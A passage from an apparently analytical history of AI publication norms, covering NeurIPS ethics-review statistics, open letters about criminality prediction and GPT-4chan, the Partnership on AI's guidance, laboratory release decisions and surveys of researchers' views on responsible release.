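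Whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on luck. NeurIPS had two independent committees review each of 882 papers that year. Bengio and colleagues report that reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but only three papers in both. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers agreed more often than chance, but an author with a questionable paper could still reasonably expect to escape notice. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers on generating faces or papers using datasets their makers had withdrawn, which the chairs found only through a late keyword search.

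The specialists disagreed less, but still often. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two specialists reviewed the same paper, both found an ethical issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in the other 26%. If they had answered at random in the same proportions, they would have disagreed in about half.

The public ethics reviews were mostly mild. Liu and colleagues read all 96, which covered 50 papers. Reviews of another 215 papers stayed private because NeurIPS had rejected the papers and the authors had not chosen to publish them. Nearly all of the 215 failed for ordinary technical reasons, but the private reviews may still be harsher than the public ones.

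Of the 96 public reviews, 51% asked authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue, and 27% recommended steps towards reducing harm, which sometimes meant only discussing possible remedies. Two thirds asked authors to add something, while only six reviews suggested removing anything, such as an experiment that predicted people's attractiveness from their faces. Some reviewers also declined to blame authors for the problems of a whole subfield. One thought it unfair to hold a single team responsible for using two large, well-established image datasets.

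Authors replied to 56 of the public reviews, and Liu and colleagues found them consistently open to at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace a dataset of 80 million small images that its makers had retracted, explaining that it had used the dataset only because an earlier conference paper had. On Bicchieri's account, the earlier paper had given the team an empirical expectation that using the dataset was normal, and the ethics reviewer supplied the normative expectation that had been missing. This is a modest success for ethics review that would not show up in a count of rejections.

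But it is hard to say how much authors conceded. They replied to 58% of the public ethics reviews, which were mostly of papers that NeurIPS accepted, but to only 31% of all ethics reviews, so many may have engaged mainly when they still hoped to be accepted. NeurIPS checked that authors had made the recommended changes only when acceptance was conditional, so other authors could promise to add a paragraph and not do it.

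### More flags, few rejections

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Ethics reviewers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reached ethics review | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | 128 | Rejection or conditional acceptance recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | 396 | Not reported |
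| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | 377 | Not reported |

The flag counts are not very precise. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, a total of 500. The following year's chairs put the 2022 total at 474.

The fall in the rate between 2022 and 2023 pleased those chairs, and NeurIPS (2023) interpreted it as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That was optimistic, because the rate rose to 5.5% a year later (NeurIPS, 2024), which by the same reasoning would mean that researchers had become less serious. The rate probably depends as much on the review form as on the papers. In 2022, 115 of the main-track flags named no particular problem, and the organisers checked these papers by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. In 2023, the form required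 reviewers who flagged a paper to name at least one problem.

The datasets track shows more clearly what happens when a problem is confirmed. In 2022 the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 of its papers. They considered two of these minor, 25 serious and four severe, and recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only for the four severe cases. The track's chairs made the final decision. The ethics chairs sought no penalty for the 25 serious problems, which is evidence against a binding norm. But ethics reviewers often told authors to improve their documentation, for example on consent and privacy. Luccioni and colleagues wanted to establish norms that would guide researchers rather than penalise them.

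Other conferences also flag many papers and reject few on ethical grounds. NAACL (2021) sent 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions to its ethics committee, and its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports seven conditional acceptances. ICLR (2023) conditionally accepted five papers, and it accepted the others in its ethics review after clarification or rejected them on technical merit. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs counted 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review and four were recommended for rejection.

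For 2026, NeurIPS describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". In rare situations, the programme committee may still reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's Code of Ethics. In past cases, NeurIPS gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Such a rejection delays authors, perhaps by a year if they wait for the next NeurIPS, but doesn't exclude them.

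The penalties in the 2026 handbook sound much tougher. NeurIPS says it may investigate violations of the code even after publication, revoke a paper's publication status, inform the authors' institutions and pass their names to other conferences. The code covers the release of models as well as the research. But the penalty clause refers to "colluding parties", which makes sense only in the handbook's rule against authors and reviewers who secretly cooperate. The organisers seem to have copied the penalties from that rule, so the list is weak evidence that they intend to penalise someone who releases a model carelessly.

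Privacy also limits how much ethics review can strengthen a norm. NeurIPS publishes ethics reviews only if the author agrees, "to minimize exposure risks" (*2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, 2024). This is humane, especially when reviewers often disagree, but a penalty changes other people's expectations only if they hear about it. In 2022, two years after NeurIPS rejected four papers over ethics, people were still asking on its reviewing site whether it could reject a technically sound paper on ethical grounds alone.

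### Two open letters

Open letters, by contrast, are public from the start but have no formal force. In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that its researchers had built software to predict from a picture of someone's face whether they were likely to be a criminal. The university claimed 80% accuracy and no racial bias, and said that Springer Nature would publish the paper in a book series. The announcement caused an outcry, and the university took it down.

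In June a group of researchers calling itself the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter, which more than 2,000 people eventually signed. The group argued that no such system could be free of racial bias, because records of arrests and convictions reflect whom the police and courts pursue as well as who commits crimes. It asked Springer to withdraw its offer to publish, explain how it had reviewed the paper and condemn this kind of research, and it asked all publishers to refuse similar studies.

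Springer replied that it had already rejected the paper. It said that the series editor had decided on 16 June, about a week before the letter appeared, and had told the authors on 22 June. If so, the letter cannot have caused the rejection, although the outcry in May may have contributed. The case is also ambiguous as evidence of a norm about harm, because an editor can reject a paper as bad science if its data cannot support its claim, without considering its consequences. The demand that publishers refuse future studies went further, and anyone who shared Domingos's worry about ideological bias would have had more reason to object to that demand than to the rejection of one weak paper.

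The second letter concerned GPT-4chan, a model that worked as intended. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released it in June 2022. He had trained an existing open language model on millions of posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for racism and other abuse. His bots then used it to post more than 30,000 messages there, mostly without telling users they were talking to a machine, and he put the model's weights on Hugging Face.

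Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then blocked downloads, but people had already copied it. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote a statement condemning the deployment, and about 360 people signed it. Liang had been one of the NeurIPS programme chairs who replaced the impact statement with the checklist a year earlier. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but found none for releasing the bots on the forum. They also acknowledged that AI researchers lacked community norms for deploying such models responsibly, so they were trying to create a norm as much as to enforce one.

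Kilcher called the affair a prank and replied that nobody had shown any actual harm. People on that forum were used to abuse, but Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that he had experimented on them without their consent, which is wrong whether or not anyone can show harm. Journals and conferences had acted on that principle before. Prunkl and colleagues describe how a computer networking conference attached a warning to a 2015 study of internet censorship because the researchers had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. The journal PNAS added an expression of concern to a study of emotions on social networks after pressure from researchers.

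The letter damaged Kilcher's reputation with some colleagues, but the following year NeurIPS accepted a paper on an open dataset for training chatbots, with Kilcher among its main authors. Accepting it was fair, because the paper had nothing to do with 4chan and its many other authors had done nothing to deserve a penalty. Still, the letter was the most prominent public condemnation of a release in these years, and it does not seem to have kept Kilcher from publishing at the field's main conference.

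### Why these cases drew a reaction

In most of these cases, critics could point to something specific that a researcher had done, such as using a retracted dataset or running a bot on a forum without disclosing that it was a bot. Others could check the facts and object without having to predict the future. A thin impact statement is harder to object to, because reasonable readers can disagree about whether four sentences on privacy are enough, and there is no obvious victim who might complain.

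It was also clear who could act. An editor could reject the criminality paper, Hugging Face could block a file, and a programme chair could make acceptance depend on removing a dataset. But a reviewer who thinks an impact statement is evasive can do little about it, and gains nothing from arguing with the authors.

Many of the penalties enforced rules on consent, privacy and sound data that mattered in medicine and psychology long before anyone worried about language models, so the reviewers and signatories did not have to agree on anything new. The targets of the letters were also relatively easy to condemn, because neither the Harrisburg team nor Kilcher ran a leading laboratory that the signatories were likely to depend on for jobs or funding. A letter from a laboratory's own researchers opposing its release of a profitable model would be much stronger evidence that the field can sanction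 its members.

The main charge in the first letter was that the research was unsound, and in the second that Kilcher had deployed the bots himself. Neither charge would have applied to the students who released OpenGPT-2.

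## Guidance without enforcement: the Partnership on AI and the laboratories

The Partnership on AI released its recommendations on responsible publication in May 2021. It could only offer advice, whereas a conference can reject a paper and an open letter can damage someone's reputation. Many of the researchers it was advising worked for companies that help to fund it.

### Who pays for the Partnership, and who belongs to it

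Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft initially supported the organisation with multi-year grants. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, these companies filled six seats on the first board and people from non-profits another six. The bylaws still require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. Companies cannot tie their main contributions to particular projects, and directors approve the general strategy but do not decide a project's conclusions. The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) shows that companies supplied 53% of revenue in 2025 and philanthropic funders 47%.

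These rules make it hard for a funder to dictate a recommendation. But the Partnership still has an incentive to avoid recommendations that would burden funders heavily, because every member company makes a yearly contribution. There is no sign that a funder interfered with the publication project, and the project's staff openly discussed that companies might use responsibility as a pretext for secrecy.

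The partners listed for 2025 include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with groups such as the BBC and UNICEF. They do not include Anthropic, Nvidia, the French developer Mistral, the Chinese developer DeepSeek or Hugging Face. Even if every partner had followed the white paper's advice, it would not have covered several important developers. Partners also never promised to follow it, and the Partnership stated that the white paper did not represent the views of any particular member.

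### From a dinner to a white paper

The project began a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2. In early March 2019 the Partnership and OpenAI hosted a dinner. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) described it the following month. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company that had made a breakthrough, for example in generating video or finding software flaws, and had to decide whether to publish it. They doubted that one company could keep such a result out of circulation for more than a few months or years, so a delay would be useful only if somebody used the time to develop defences. Many guests also thought it easier to change a project at the design stage than to withhold the finished work.

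Afterwards the hosts surveyed 20 researchers. Some thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, some thought a review before publication might be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But Leibowicz and colleagues found agreement that if the field did restrict openness, everybody should work to the same standard. The sample was small and the hosts called it unscientific, but agreement on a shared standard despite disagreement about its content fits Bicchieri's account, because someone willing to hold work back only if others do will want a common rule even before deciding what it should be.

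Over the next two years the Partnership consulted small groups, held a workshop at NeurIPS 2020 and studied how biologists and computer security researchers handle dangerous information. In 2020 it advertised for a research fellow to work on the question for six to twelve months. The advertisement, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, listed coordination problems and a lack of resources as the main obstacles to responsible publication. In its eventual white paper, the Partnership thanked 29 outsiders by name, many of them specialists in ethics or policy. They knew the debate well, but few were typical of the researchers who submit to NeurIPS.

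The Partnership tried to reach a wider group in May 2020, when it held two public meetings with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit founded in 2018. That September the institute published its own submission, *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which argued that publication norms were hard to create because AI research, development and funding were fragmented. It said the existing norms were also fragmented and often contradictory.

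This was an informed opinion rather than a finding, since the institute did not measure fragmentation and gave few examples of conflicting norms. The Partnership's project page gave better, though hypothetical, examples of situations in which even responsible researchers cannot satisfy everyone. In one, a team withholds its training data as a precaution, and a conference that requires authors to publish their data rejects the paper. In another, a team discovers a serious risk halfway through a project, but its funding is conditional on publishing everything.

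The Montreal submission also proposed something more forceful than anything the Partnership later recommended. Reviewers would take a list of risks, each weighted by severity, and score the likelihood of each from 0 to 5. They would multiply each weight by its score and add up the results, and the conference would average the reviewers' totals. A paper whose average exceeded some threshold could be rejected, sent to outside experts for further review, or held to stricter conditions for publication.

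Suppose a reviewer gives a voice-cloning paper a likelihood of 4 for fraud, which has a weight of 5, and a likelihood of 2 for invasion of privacy, which has a weight of 3. The paper scores 26. A paper with nine minor risks, each with a weight of 1 and a likelihood of 3, scores 27 and looks worse. The scheme would also depend on reviewers agreeing about risk, and the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 rarely did.

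The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) considered the objection that strict rules would create a "black market" for risky research. It replied that researchers need recognised publications for their careers, so they would have little reason to release rejected work by other means. That reply is weak in machine learning, where the students who released OpenGPT-2 got plenty of attention from a blog post and a download link.

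### Six recommendations and their costs

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made two recommendations to researchers, two to research leaders, and two to conferences and journals. The Partnership itself discussed many of their drawbacks.

| Audience | Recommendation | Likely cost of following it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report the paper's motivation and contribution, its possible consequences and the computing power used | Some hours per paper; rivals learn what resources the team had |
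| Researchers | Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research | Time, and perhaps some awkwardness with colleagues |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences early in a project | Staff time, delay, and sometimes a changed or abandoned project |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harmful consequences | Little effort, but possibly bad publicity or a worried client |
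| Conferences and journals | Make engagement with consequences part of peer review | More work for reviewers who are already overstretched |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate review for risky papers | Finding experts, perhaps paying them, and disputes with authors |

Researchers were to discuss the consequences of their work in proportion to what their paper contributed. For a small improvement to face recognition, they could cite an existing discussion of surveillance and add a sentence or two about what their improvement changed. For a breakthrough, they would write a longer discussion. This approach would have prevented many of the generic paragraphs of 2020 and left theorists with little to write.

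The Partnership worried that authors would play down their contribution to avoid the work. This was probably not a big problem, because authors have a much stronger incentive to exaggerate their contribution to get the paper accepted. An author who claimed a major advance in the introduction could hardly call it negligible in the section on consequences.

The two recommendations to conferences addressed the risk that an author who was frank about a paper's dangers might alert reviewers to a reason to reject it. Ordinary reviewers would judge only how well the author had thought about consequences, much as they judge whether an author knows the earlier literature. A separate group with broader expertise would decide whether the research was too dangerous to publish as it stood, without relying only on the dangers the author had admitted. This improves on the 2020 rule, but the specialists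 would still read the author's statement, so candour would remain somewhat risky.

A researcher who raises concerns could lose the most. The Partnership acknowledged that such a person might lose funding, face a public backlash, or see a rival publish first during a long review. It asked leaders to support and commend these researchers, but a manager's praise does little to make up for losing credit for a discovery.

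The project had started with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, but the Partnership on AI did not ask laboratories to do the same in any of its six recommendations. It mainly asked people to disclose more. It considered it responsible to publish most research as widely as possible, and offered redaction, staged release and restricted access as options for the rare paper that a review had found to be a serious risk.

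The Partnership on AI's staff had earlier explored stronger measures. Its project page listed several ways to time a release. A team could wait until safeguards were ready, announce a date in advance, or hold back until another group was about to publish something similar. To protect the credit of researchers who waited, the staff considered having them publish a cryptographic hash of their paper, a short code computed from the file. The hash does not reveal the paper's contents, but it can later prove that the file existed when the hash was published.

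This idea deserved more attention than it seems to have received. In the two-laboratory example from the start of this history, a laboratory that checks while its rival posts gets 0, and the rival gets 3. If registering the work lets the laboratory that checks keep *c* of those 3 units, the rival gets 3 − *c*. When the rival checks, a laboratory gets 2 by checking and 3 − *c* by posting. When the rival posts, it gets *c* by checking and 1 by posting. Checking is therefore the better choice in both cases if *c* is greater than 1, and neither trust nor penalties are needed.

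That would not be a binding norm as defined here, since nobody would be following it at a disadvantage, but it could prevent just as much harm. It would work best for academics, who compete for priority. A hash would not help a company win customers, so *c* might remain close to zero for a company racing to sell a product.

### What became of the recommendations

The clearest evidence of uptake comes from the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Thirteen days after the white paper appeared, the journal welcomed its "timely advice" in the editorial *How to be responsible in AI publication* (2021). *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the journal cited the white paper when it announced that it would ask for an ethical statement in papers about identifying people and related sensitive data.

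This was a real change of policy, but narrower than the Partnership had recommended. The journal also had a connection to the Partnership's work, since the white paper thanks Liesbeth Venema, who worked at the journal, for a significant contribution. The journal's publisher, Springer Nature, had been the target of the open letter about predicting criminality from faces the year before, so the journal had its own reason to tighten its rules for this kind of paper.

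It is harder to say that conferences followed the Partnership's recommendations, because some had acted before the white paper appeared. NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020 and announced its checklist in March 2021, about six weeks before the Partnership praised the checklist in the white paper. The Partnership's workshops may have influenced the organisers, several of whom knew its staff, but the published recommendations came too late to have shaped either measure. NeurIPS later adopted a code of ethics that encourages "more purposeful dissemination" of models and datasets. This fits the Partnership's advice, but the code came out of NeurIPS's own effort over several years.

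In December 2022 Srikumar and colleagues wrote of the "low uptake" of ethics review and reported that most conferences and journals had not started it. They noted that leading computer vision conferences had no ethics review process, even though their papers are closer to applications in policing and employment than most NeurIPS papers are. Srikumar and several co-authors worked at the Partnership and wanted these practices to spread, so their report of low uptake is credible.

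Eight of that article's eleven authors had also helped with the white paper or commented on it. Rosie Campbell, who had led the project, had since moved to OpenAI. Grace Abuhamad, who had surveyed NeurIPS authors in 2020, and Carolyn Ashurst contributed to both documents. A norm could hold within a reference network this small without reaching most of the field.

The Partnership also followed up with organisers directly, at a workshop it held in February 2022 with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Their report, *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), suggested measures for conferences to try, including combining checklists with open-ended statements, training reviewers through exercises, giving awards for ethically careful papers, and letting authors revise and resubmit so that they had less reason to rush. The participants noted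 that these measures would need money from sponsors.

The project seems to have wound down after that, without any public failure. The Partnership's report on its work in 2025 covers labour, synthetic media, the use of AI in companies and the documentation of large models, but not publication norms. No laboratory seems to have announced that it was adopting the two recommendations to research leaders. Some companies did introduce ethics reviews of their own research. Srikumar and colleagues welcomed these reviews but did not attribute them to the white paper.

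This silence does not mean that researchers rejected the guidance. If a research group started discussing misuse at its weekly meeting because somebody had read the white paper, there would be no public record of it. People also rarely cite a source for a habit, and an author who met the same ideas in the NeurIPS checklist might never have heard of the Partnership. The absence of a quarrel like the one over GPT-2 does not suggest approval either, since people have little reason to argue about advice they can freely ignore.

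### From papers to products

In 2021 the Partnership noted that companies often blur the line between publishing research and launching a product, and that they had no common rules for product launches. In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued joint principles, *Best practices for deploying language models*. The three companies recommended that developers publish and enforce rules against misuse, test models and document their weaknesses, and work with outsiders, including by disclosing what they learn about safety and misuse.

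By 2022 all three signatories sold access to language models over the internet, and most of the principles suited that business better than they suited competitors that published their models' weights. A company that sells access needs terms of use anyway and can cut off customers who break them, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights. AI21's signature is therefore weak evidence that it had changed its mind since 2019, when it followed OpenAI's example while doubting the danger. The promise to disclose lessons about misuse is better evidence of a norm, because keeping it could embarrass a company and help its rivals.

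In October 2023 the Partnership returned to release decisions with the Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023), which covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that worked on it. It recommended staged releases and restricted access for the most advanced models until their developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards, and it included guidelines for open models. The guidance was much closer to OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 than the white paper had been, though it applied to a small class of models.

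The blogger Tim Boucher objected to the guidance after using the Partnership's website to generate advice for someone planning an open release of a frontier model. He described the result as "a slap on the wrist" that amounted to telling the developer not to do it. He had a point, because the guidance told developers to start with restricted access and consider open availability later. An open release cannot start that way, since nobody can recall published weights.

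Boucher was only one critic, and other supporters of open models cooperated. One company praised the guidance as a framework for deploying models "through an open approach". The code-sharing site GitHub later co-hosted a workshop with the Partnership on reducing the risks of open models. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* called the resulting report, published in July 2024, an important step forward. The report divided responsibility among the people who build, host, adapt and serve a model, which placed less of a burden on the original developer than a delay would have.

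The prospect of regulation may explain some of the industry's interest in guidance. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect the weights of unreleased models. McKay's *Partnership on AI Releases Initial Guidance for Safe AI Model Deployment* reports that the Partnership presented its guidance at a policy forum in London that autumn, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety. A company that expects regulation has a reason to help write a voluntary version first. Its support may still be sincere, but support at such a time is weak evidence of a norm among researchers.

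### What laboratories held back, and why

The parts of a system that a company withholds can indicate whether it is more worried about misuse or competition. A fraudster or propagandist mainly needs a working model, so a company worried about misuse should be most careful with the weights and unrestricted access. A rival laboratory also wants to know how the model was built, so a company worried about competition should be most careful with methods and data. The test is imperfect, since methods can help someone build a dangerous model later.

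In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights, and its technical report left out the model's size, training method and data. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Competition explains the omission of details such as size better than safety does, because knowing a model's size is of little use to a fraudster. OpenAI could reply that secrecy also slows down careless imitators. It had disclosed much more about GPT-2, including the model's size.

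Google DeepMind's restrictions are easier to interpret. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the company had made it harder to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini model look bad. Neither kind of paper is especially likely to help a criminal, and a norm of preventing harm would favour publishing an unflattering result about a model's safety. If these accounts are right, the main motive was commercial.

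The embargo also suggests that a laboratory can delay publication even in such a fast-moving field, despite the old argument that delay is impractical. Six months is about as long as it took for a model as good as GPT-2 to become freely available. DeepMind's researchers depend on publications as much as other researchers do, but the company could make them wait by withholding permission to publish. The early internal review that the Partnership recommended requires much the same procedures, which DeepMind seems to have set up to protect an advantage.

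The Partnership on AI had already warned that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Outsiders could rarely detect this because companies seldom publish the reasons for their decisions.

A norm more plausibly explains Anthropic's restraint with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, explaining that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that defenders needed a head start. It restricted access, which is what an attacker would want, and limiting sales of its most capable model presumably cost it some revenue.

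The decision also followed computer security's norm of responsible disclosure. The Partnership's staff, like EFF, had doubted that this practice could work for AI, but in this case there were obvious people to warn who could fix the flaws. Commercial interest is also part of the explanation, since the announcement advertised the model's abilities and some of the chosen companies were valuable customers or partners. No American law required Anthropic to withhold the model, though a company whose product enabled a wave of break-ins could expect governments to respond.

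Developers of open-weight models made the opposite choice throughout this period. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, and DeepSeek released the weights and training methods of its R1 model in January 2025. Neither published its training data, which can be a competitive asset and can raise copyright and privacy problems if released. Preventing misuse does not seem to have been the reason for withholding the data, since both companies released what a misuser needs most. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions the non-profit Allen Institute for AI among the developers that do publish everything, though the institute had once kept the largest version of Grover from the public.

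Open release can reflect a considered judgement about harm. Smith and colleagues point to research suggesting that many harms depend more on how capable and available a model is than on whether its weights are public, since people also misuse closed models on a large scale. On this view, what matters is how much risk an open release adds. But they also describe the choice between open and closed as a "strategic calculation" shaped by business models, regulation and long-term position. A company that is behind its rivals may gain users by giving its model away, while a company that is ahead has more to gain from selling access.

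Governments have pressed for openness as well as caution. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 treated open models as a strategic priority, and France has paid for open-source tools to strengthen its independence in AI. In late 2026 companies in the United States, France and China were still publishing the weights of large new models.

A laboratory deciding whether to withhold its weights therefore cannot expect the whole industry to do the same. It may expect this of its closest competitors, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the weights of their best models. But each also sells access to those models, which gives it a commercial reason to withhold the weights. Testing whether these laboratories would penalise one another for a careless release would require a case in which one of them had more to gain from publishing its best model's weights than from selling access to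 the model.

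## Private endorsement: what surveys of researchers show

The most direct way to measure endorsement is to ask researchers what they believe, and several teams have done so since 2019. In the larger surveys, most respondents favoured some form of caution or responsibility. This seems at first to conflict with how little many authors did when conferences asked them to write about harm.

### Support for review before publication

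In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the largest GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They asked whether research institutions "should practice pre-publication review", defined as a strong norm or policy of "informed, substantive, and serious" discussion about the ethics of publishing. Fifty-nine percent agreed, including 20% who agreed strongly.

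This was support only for discussion, and a laboratory could seriously discuss every paper and still publish them all. The wording also made disagreement awkward, since few people want to oppose informed and substantive discussion. The result therefore suggests support for something like the Partnership on AI's later advice to research leaders, but it is much weaker evidence of support for staged release.

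The researchers also rated how openly authors should share seven parts of their work. While 84% said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Each respondent saw three of the seven parts, so each figure is based on roughly 225 answers and has a margin of error of about five percentage points. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, but not forced, to share code, data and trained models. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

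These answers make the ridicule of OpenAI look less representative. Most researchers apparently accepted that a team could have a good reason to withhold a model's weights, so the critics may have been a vocal minority or may have objected mainly to OpenAI's reasons and its publicity. But the 78% who chose something less than "every time" weren't necessarily worried about misuse. Someone might excuse a team from sharing a model because the file is huge or an employer owns it.

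Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The list included the Partnership on AI and scientific associations such as AAAI. Researchers placed relatively high trust in scientific and international organisations. The United Nations averaged 1.74, while the US military averaged 0.73 among researchers working in the United States. But no body on the list averaged much above 2, "a fair amount". Researchers may also trust an association's intentions without wanting it to decide when they publish.

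The survey came closest to measuring sanctions in its questions about military work. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Respondents risked nothing by saying this in a questionnaire, but in 2018 some 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew it. Zhang and colleagues report no similar question about publication, such as what respondents would do if their laboratory released a risky model without review. The answers would have been better evidence of whether a norm was binding than the 59%.

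### What researchers expected their colleagues to think

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) analyses answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the Association for Computational Linguistics' venues in about three years, which was about 5% of everyone who met that criterion.

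Of those who took a side, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use "in harmful ways". The survey offered no neutral option, so the 59% includes people who agreed only slightly. Women (74%) agreed more often than men (53%). Michael and colleagues admit that the statement is vague, because the right answer depends on how easy the misuse is and how the developer releases the system.

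Respondents also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends partly on such beliefs. If most researchers supported restraint but each thought hardly anyone else did, they might all keep quiet and release their models. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. On the question about releases, however, the average prediction was 57%, which was almost exactly right.

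Respondents were much less accurate about some other subjects:

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% | 57% |
| Ethics can be at odds with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| Better data and accuracy can in principle solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Anonymous review justifies restricting what authors share during review | 63% | 51% |

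The last statement concerns an actual publication norm. Conferences on language research then had stricter rules than NeurIPS about posting preprints during review, and people had argued fiercely about these rules on Twitter. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the rules seemed more numerous than they were. Someone who judged the field's opinion of GPT-2 from Twitter in 2019 could have made the same mistake.

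Individual predictions can also be far off even when their average is accurate. In the survey, 41% of respondents agreed that governments should regulate NLP, and the average prediction was about right, but 31% predicted that fewer than one in five would agree. Across the survey, individual predictions were off by roughly 20 percentage points. Part of that error arises only because respondents chose among ranges such as 40–60% and the analysis used the midpoints. Still, many respondents probably misjudged their colleagues' views on releases, some guessing too high and others too low.

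Researchers can be right about their colleagues' opinions and still not know what those colleagues will do. Suppose a laboratory in the two-laboratory example takes the predicted 57% as the chance that its rival will check. Checking is then the better choice only if the penalty for posting exceeds about 1.75, which is more than the extra gain of 1 from posting alone. The students who released OpenGPT-2 faced almost no penalty, so knowing that most colleagues disapproved would not have been enough to change their choice.

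The survey represents some researchers better than others. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the association's members, while people in China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members. Twitter was how 37% of respondents had heard about the survey. The shortage of respondents in China matters especially for questions about release, since Chinese companies have become leading publishers of model weights.

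### Concern and action in the same people

Asking the same people what they believe and what they do would be more informative. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues did this in a survey for *Thorny Roses* (2023). The survey was about dual use, which they define as the malicious reuse of work created without harmful intent. Of the 256 people from the NLP community who took part between April and June 2022, only 48 finished the questionnaire.

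Of these 48, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing. Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge that people who cared about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, though one person who finished wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

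Nearly a third of respondents took no precautions, and the share in the wider field was probably higher, because respondents were likely more interested in misuse than most researchers.

However, a study of published papers would miss the most common precaution, which was the choice of research topic. About 23% tried to choose tasks that they thought people were unlikely to misuse. A researcher who drops the idea of a system for profiling people and works on parsing instead has acted on a concern about harm, perhaps at some sacrifice, but has no reason to mention it in an impact statement. Others wrote ethics statements or limited access to their data or models.

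Respondents mostly considered misuse when choosing a project or writing the paper, and less often after submitting it. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. Kaffee and colleagues responded by proposing another checklist, with questions such as whether an ethics board had reviewed the work for dual use. The checklist would have made it easier to see when authors had done nothing about misuse, though the experience of NeurIPS and the language conferences suggests that many would have answered briefly.

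### Has opinion moved?

A much larger survey followed in June and July 2024. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of the number invited. The response rate they give, 7.6%, counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects on the world. Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, a term that O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left undefined. If everyone answered both questions, at least a sixth of respondents held both views. The views are compatible, but a developer who holds both is in a difficult position with a dangerous model, because publishing weights is irreversible.

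The survey also asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a moral division of labour, in which scientists are responsible for research and society is responsible for how people use it. That division fits poorly with the view of the two thirds who would hold creators responsible. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes researchers' views on responsibility as "diverse and divergent".

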